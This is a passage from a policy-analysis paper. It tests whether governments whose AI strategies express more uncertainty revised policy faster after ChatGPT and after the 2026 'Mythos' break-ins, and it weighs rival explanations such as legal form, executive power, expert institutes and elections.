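For the rank correlation, it is enough to place the five open cases in a tie behind Britain and the United States, the two that have acted. Leaving out the open cases would discard the fact that they have already taken longer than those two, and giving each a lag of exactly 242 days would be wrong because nobody knows when they will act.

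On that basis the coefficient for the total score is 0.84. The 0.79 threshold assumes no ties, so it is safer to count the possibilities directly. There are 42 ways to choose which government acts first and which acts second, and in two of them those are the two governments with the highest scores. Chance alone would produce a result this strong in 2 of 42 cases, or 4.8%, just under the usual 5% limit.

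The apparent support for the hypothesis depends on which British document is scored. The test uses the Action Plan of January 2025, which scores 5. The government's progress review a year later scored only 2, and using that score reduces the coefficient to 0.05. Counting the Singaporean and Canadian strategies as responses would lower the original coefficient to below 0.5. If the £90 million does not count as a response to Mythos, the United States moves into first place and the original coefficient rises slightly, to 0.88.

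The adaptive markers alone give a coefficient of exactly zero. In 11 pairs of governments, at least one has acted, so it is clear which was faster. The government with more adaptive points was faster in four of these pairs and slower in four, which cancel out, and the other three pairs were tied on points. The government with the higher total score was faster in 10 of the 11.

| Surprise | Total uncertainty score | Adaptive markers alone |
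|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Mythos and the break-ins, 2026 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

Running four tests also makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

Comparing each government with itself over time holds many national differences constant. Britain's lag fell from 145 days to 15, while its score fell from 6 to 5 and its adaptive points from 2 to 1. The American lag fell from 334 days to 56, while the score rose from 0 to 6. Both governments became much faster, but only the United States had begun to express more doubt in its writing.

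### Other reasons some governments are faster

The simplest rival explanation is legal form. A minister can announce funding or a president can sign an order in a day, but a statute needs a vote and usually years of drafting. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve from month to month while major laws take years. The two slowest responses after ChatGPT were the two statutes, which would happen only one time in 21 if the order were random. In Britain, ministers announced money for cyber security in April 2026, while a cyber security bill that had already passed its committee stage was still waiting to return to Parliament in May, according to DSIT (2026).

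Executive power also affects how fast a government can act. British ministers set up their 2023 taskforce to work with the same "agility and delegated authority" as the team that had bought COVID-19 vaccines, according to UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The European Commission has no comparable freedom, because it shares lawmaking with the European Parliament and the member states. Regulators with existing powers can also move quickly. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) dates Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to the end of March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law, as IAPP's *The latest dimension of the global race for an AI governance framework* explains, and the service returned a few weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes. Ranking national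 responses by speed would therefore put Italy ahead of Britain, even though Italy had made no new AI policy.

Governments may also respond faster when leading AI developers work in their country. Britain, home of Google DeepMind, was the first to respond after ChatGPT, followed by China and the United States. If the order were random, the chance of those three taking the first three places would be one in 35. Access probably mattered even more in 2026. Project Glasswing's launch partners were American organisations such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and officials in Tokyo or Ottawa may have had little information beyond Anthropic's own description of the model. China is the exception, since it has leading developers but has not made a binding response.

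Expert staff could explain why Britain and the United States became faster. Neither had an institute for testing advanced AI when ChatGPT appeared, but by 2026 both did. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, and in an April letter to business leaders, ministers credited it with giving them an independent assessment of what current models can do. They told companies to plan for those abilities to increase rapidly over the next year. Staff who follow AI closely could also make a strategy more candid. Candour and speed would then appear together even if neither caused the other. That would fit the scores, in which points for hedged and scenario-based language track the speed of revision more closely than points for adaptive language do.

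Elections can speed up policymaking or lead to its reversal. The European elections of June 2024 gave negotiators a deadline for the AI Act, so they probably finished sooner than they would have otherwise. In Washington in 2025, a newly elected government undid its predecessor's work.

Some research addresses two other explanations, the availability of a worked-out proposal and public attention. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2025) sets out to extend a theory whose core assumption is that policy change is more likely when a worked-out proposal is already available. The EU was slow even with a complete draft law, though it would surely have been slower without one. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* tests whether public attention predicts regulation, but the results were inconclusive because laws, news coverage and new capabilities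 might just be rising together.

Explanations like these are easy to find after seeing the results, which makes them look stronger than they are. Statistics can't separate them here either. A model with the uncertainty score, legal form, executive power, hosting, expert staff, elections and a baseline has seven unknowns, which can usually fit seven lags perfectly whether or not the explanations are true. Testing them would require many more governments or many more surprises.

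### Reversals and postponements

Governments can change their AI policies without having learned anything new about AI. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order of October 2023. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section reproduces the order he issued three days later, in which he described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and told officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order. He cited no new finding about what AI could do. Counting every policy change as adaptation would make this one of the fastest adaptations on record.

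National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to speed up its AI purchases, replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) cites an analysis that links one of the memorandum's main clauses, which stops companies from disabling AI systems the government uses, to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum is therefore partly a reversal and partly a response to a supplier. It contains one adaptive measure, a yearly review of the rules on autonomous weapons. Counting the memorandum as a response to Mythos would not change the ranking, because the June order came three days earlier.

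The Digital Omnibus mainly gives companies more time before several duties for high-risk AI systems apply. Delaying a rule can be a sensible response to evidence, for instance that the technical standards companies need are not ready, but that evidence is about the rule, not about AI. If AI is advancing faster than legislators expected, a delay widens the gap between AI and regulation that the rule was meant to close.

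The lags do not include failed laws. Canada's government introduced its AI and Data Act before ChatGPT's release, and ministers spent more than two years on it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that the act failed in the House of Commons. Canada's lag of 494 days therefore measures the speed of its spending and is weak evidence of its ability to regulate.

### Was fast revision good revision?

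A government can revise a policy quickly but weaken it in the process. The first draft of the American order of June 2026 would have given the government 90 days with new models. Trump delayed the signing by about two weeks because companies feared overregulation, and the final version allows 30 days and rules out any licensing requirement. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order "an important step in the right direction", but told CGTN (2026) that the government must be able to block dangerous releases. The voluntary framework that followed in August is not public, and smaller AI companies are unhappy about that (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge the framework, which may make it harder for the government to discover its mistakes.

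The administration could also act quickly and forcefully. On 12 June, 66 days after the Mythos announcement, the Commerce Department imposed binding export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that Chinese or Russian agencies might get them. Anthropic then shut off access worldwide. The controls may have kept a dangerous tool from some attackers, but they also took the models away from people who could have used them to find flaws in their own systems. A rule developed more slowly might have distinguished between the two groups.

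Britain's fast response was small, at £90 million over three years, or roughly £5 a year for each of the country's five and a half million businesses. Its later programmes only partly matched what the break-ins had shown. A team to respond to incidents involving AI agents clearly follows from the break-ins, but they offered no new evidence on biosecurity. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the break-ins. If so, getting AI developers to follow known rules may help more than a new programme.

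A quick decision can still be useful later if it builds something lasting. The 2023 taskforce was mostly meant to help Britain build and adopt AI, with safety as one of several aims, but it became the AI Security Institute and survived a change of government. Three years later, its staff could test Mythos within weeks. Biden's order was issued after 334 days and lasted 448. The EU took almost twice as long to act, but its rules for general-purpose models are still in force, and they impose duties on developers that the American order leaves voluntary.

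Chinese regulators were both fast and careful. They published a strict draft of their generative AI measures in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT, and invited comments. The final version in July was "*much* less strict", according to a post by the China specialist Matt Sheehan quoted in Interconnected's *EU China US three different attitudes toward AI regulation* (2023). Companies learned early what worried officials, and officials learned which demands were impossible to meet before anyone had to obey them. Mistakes in an early draft that officials expect to change do much less harm than mistakes in an early law. Softer rules are not always better, though, and the companies had an interest in weakening these.
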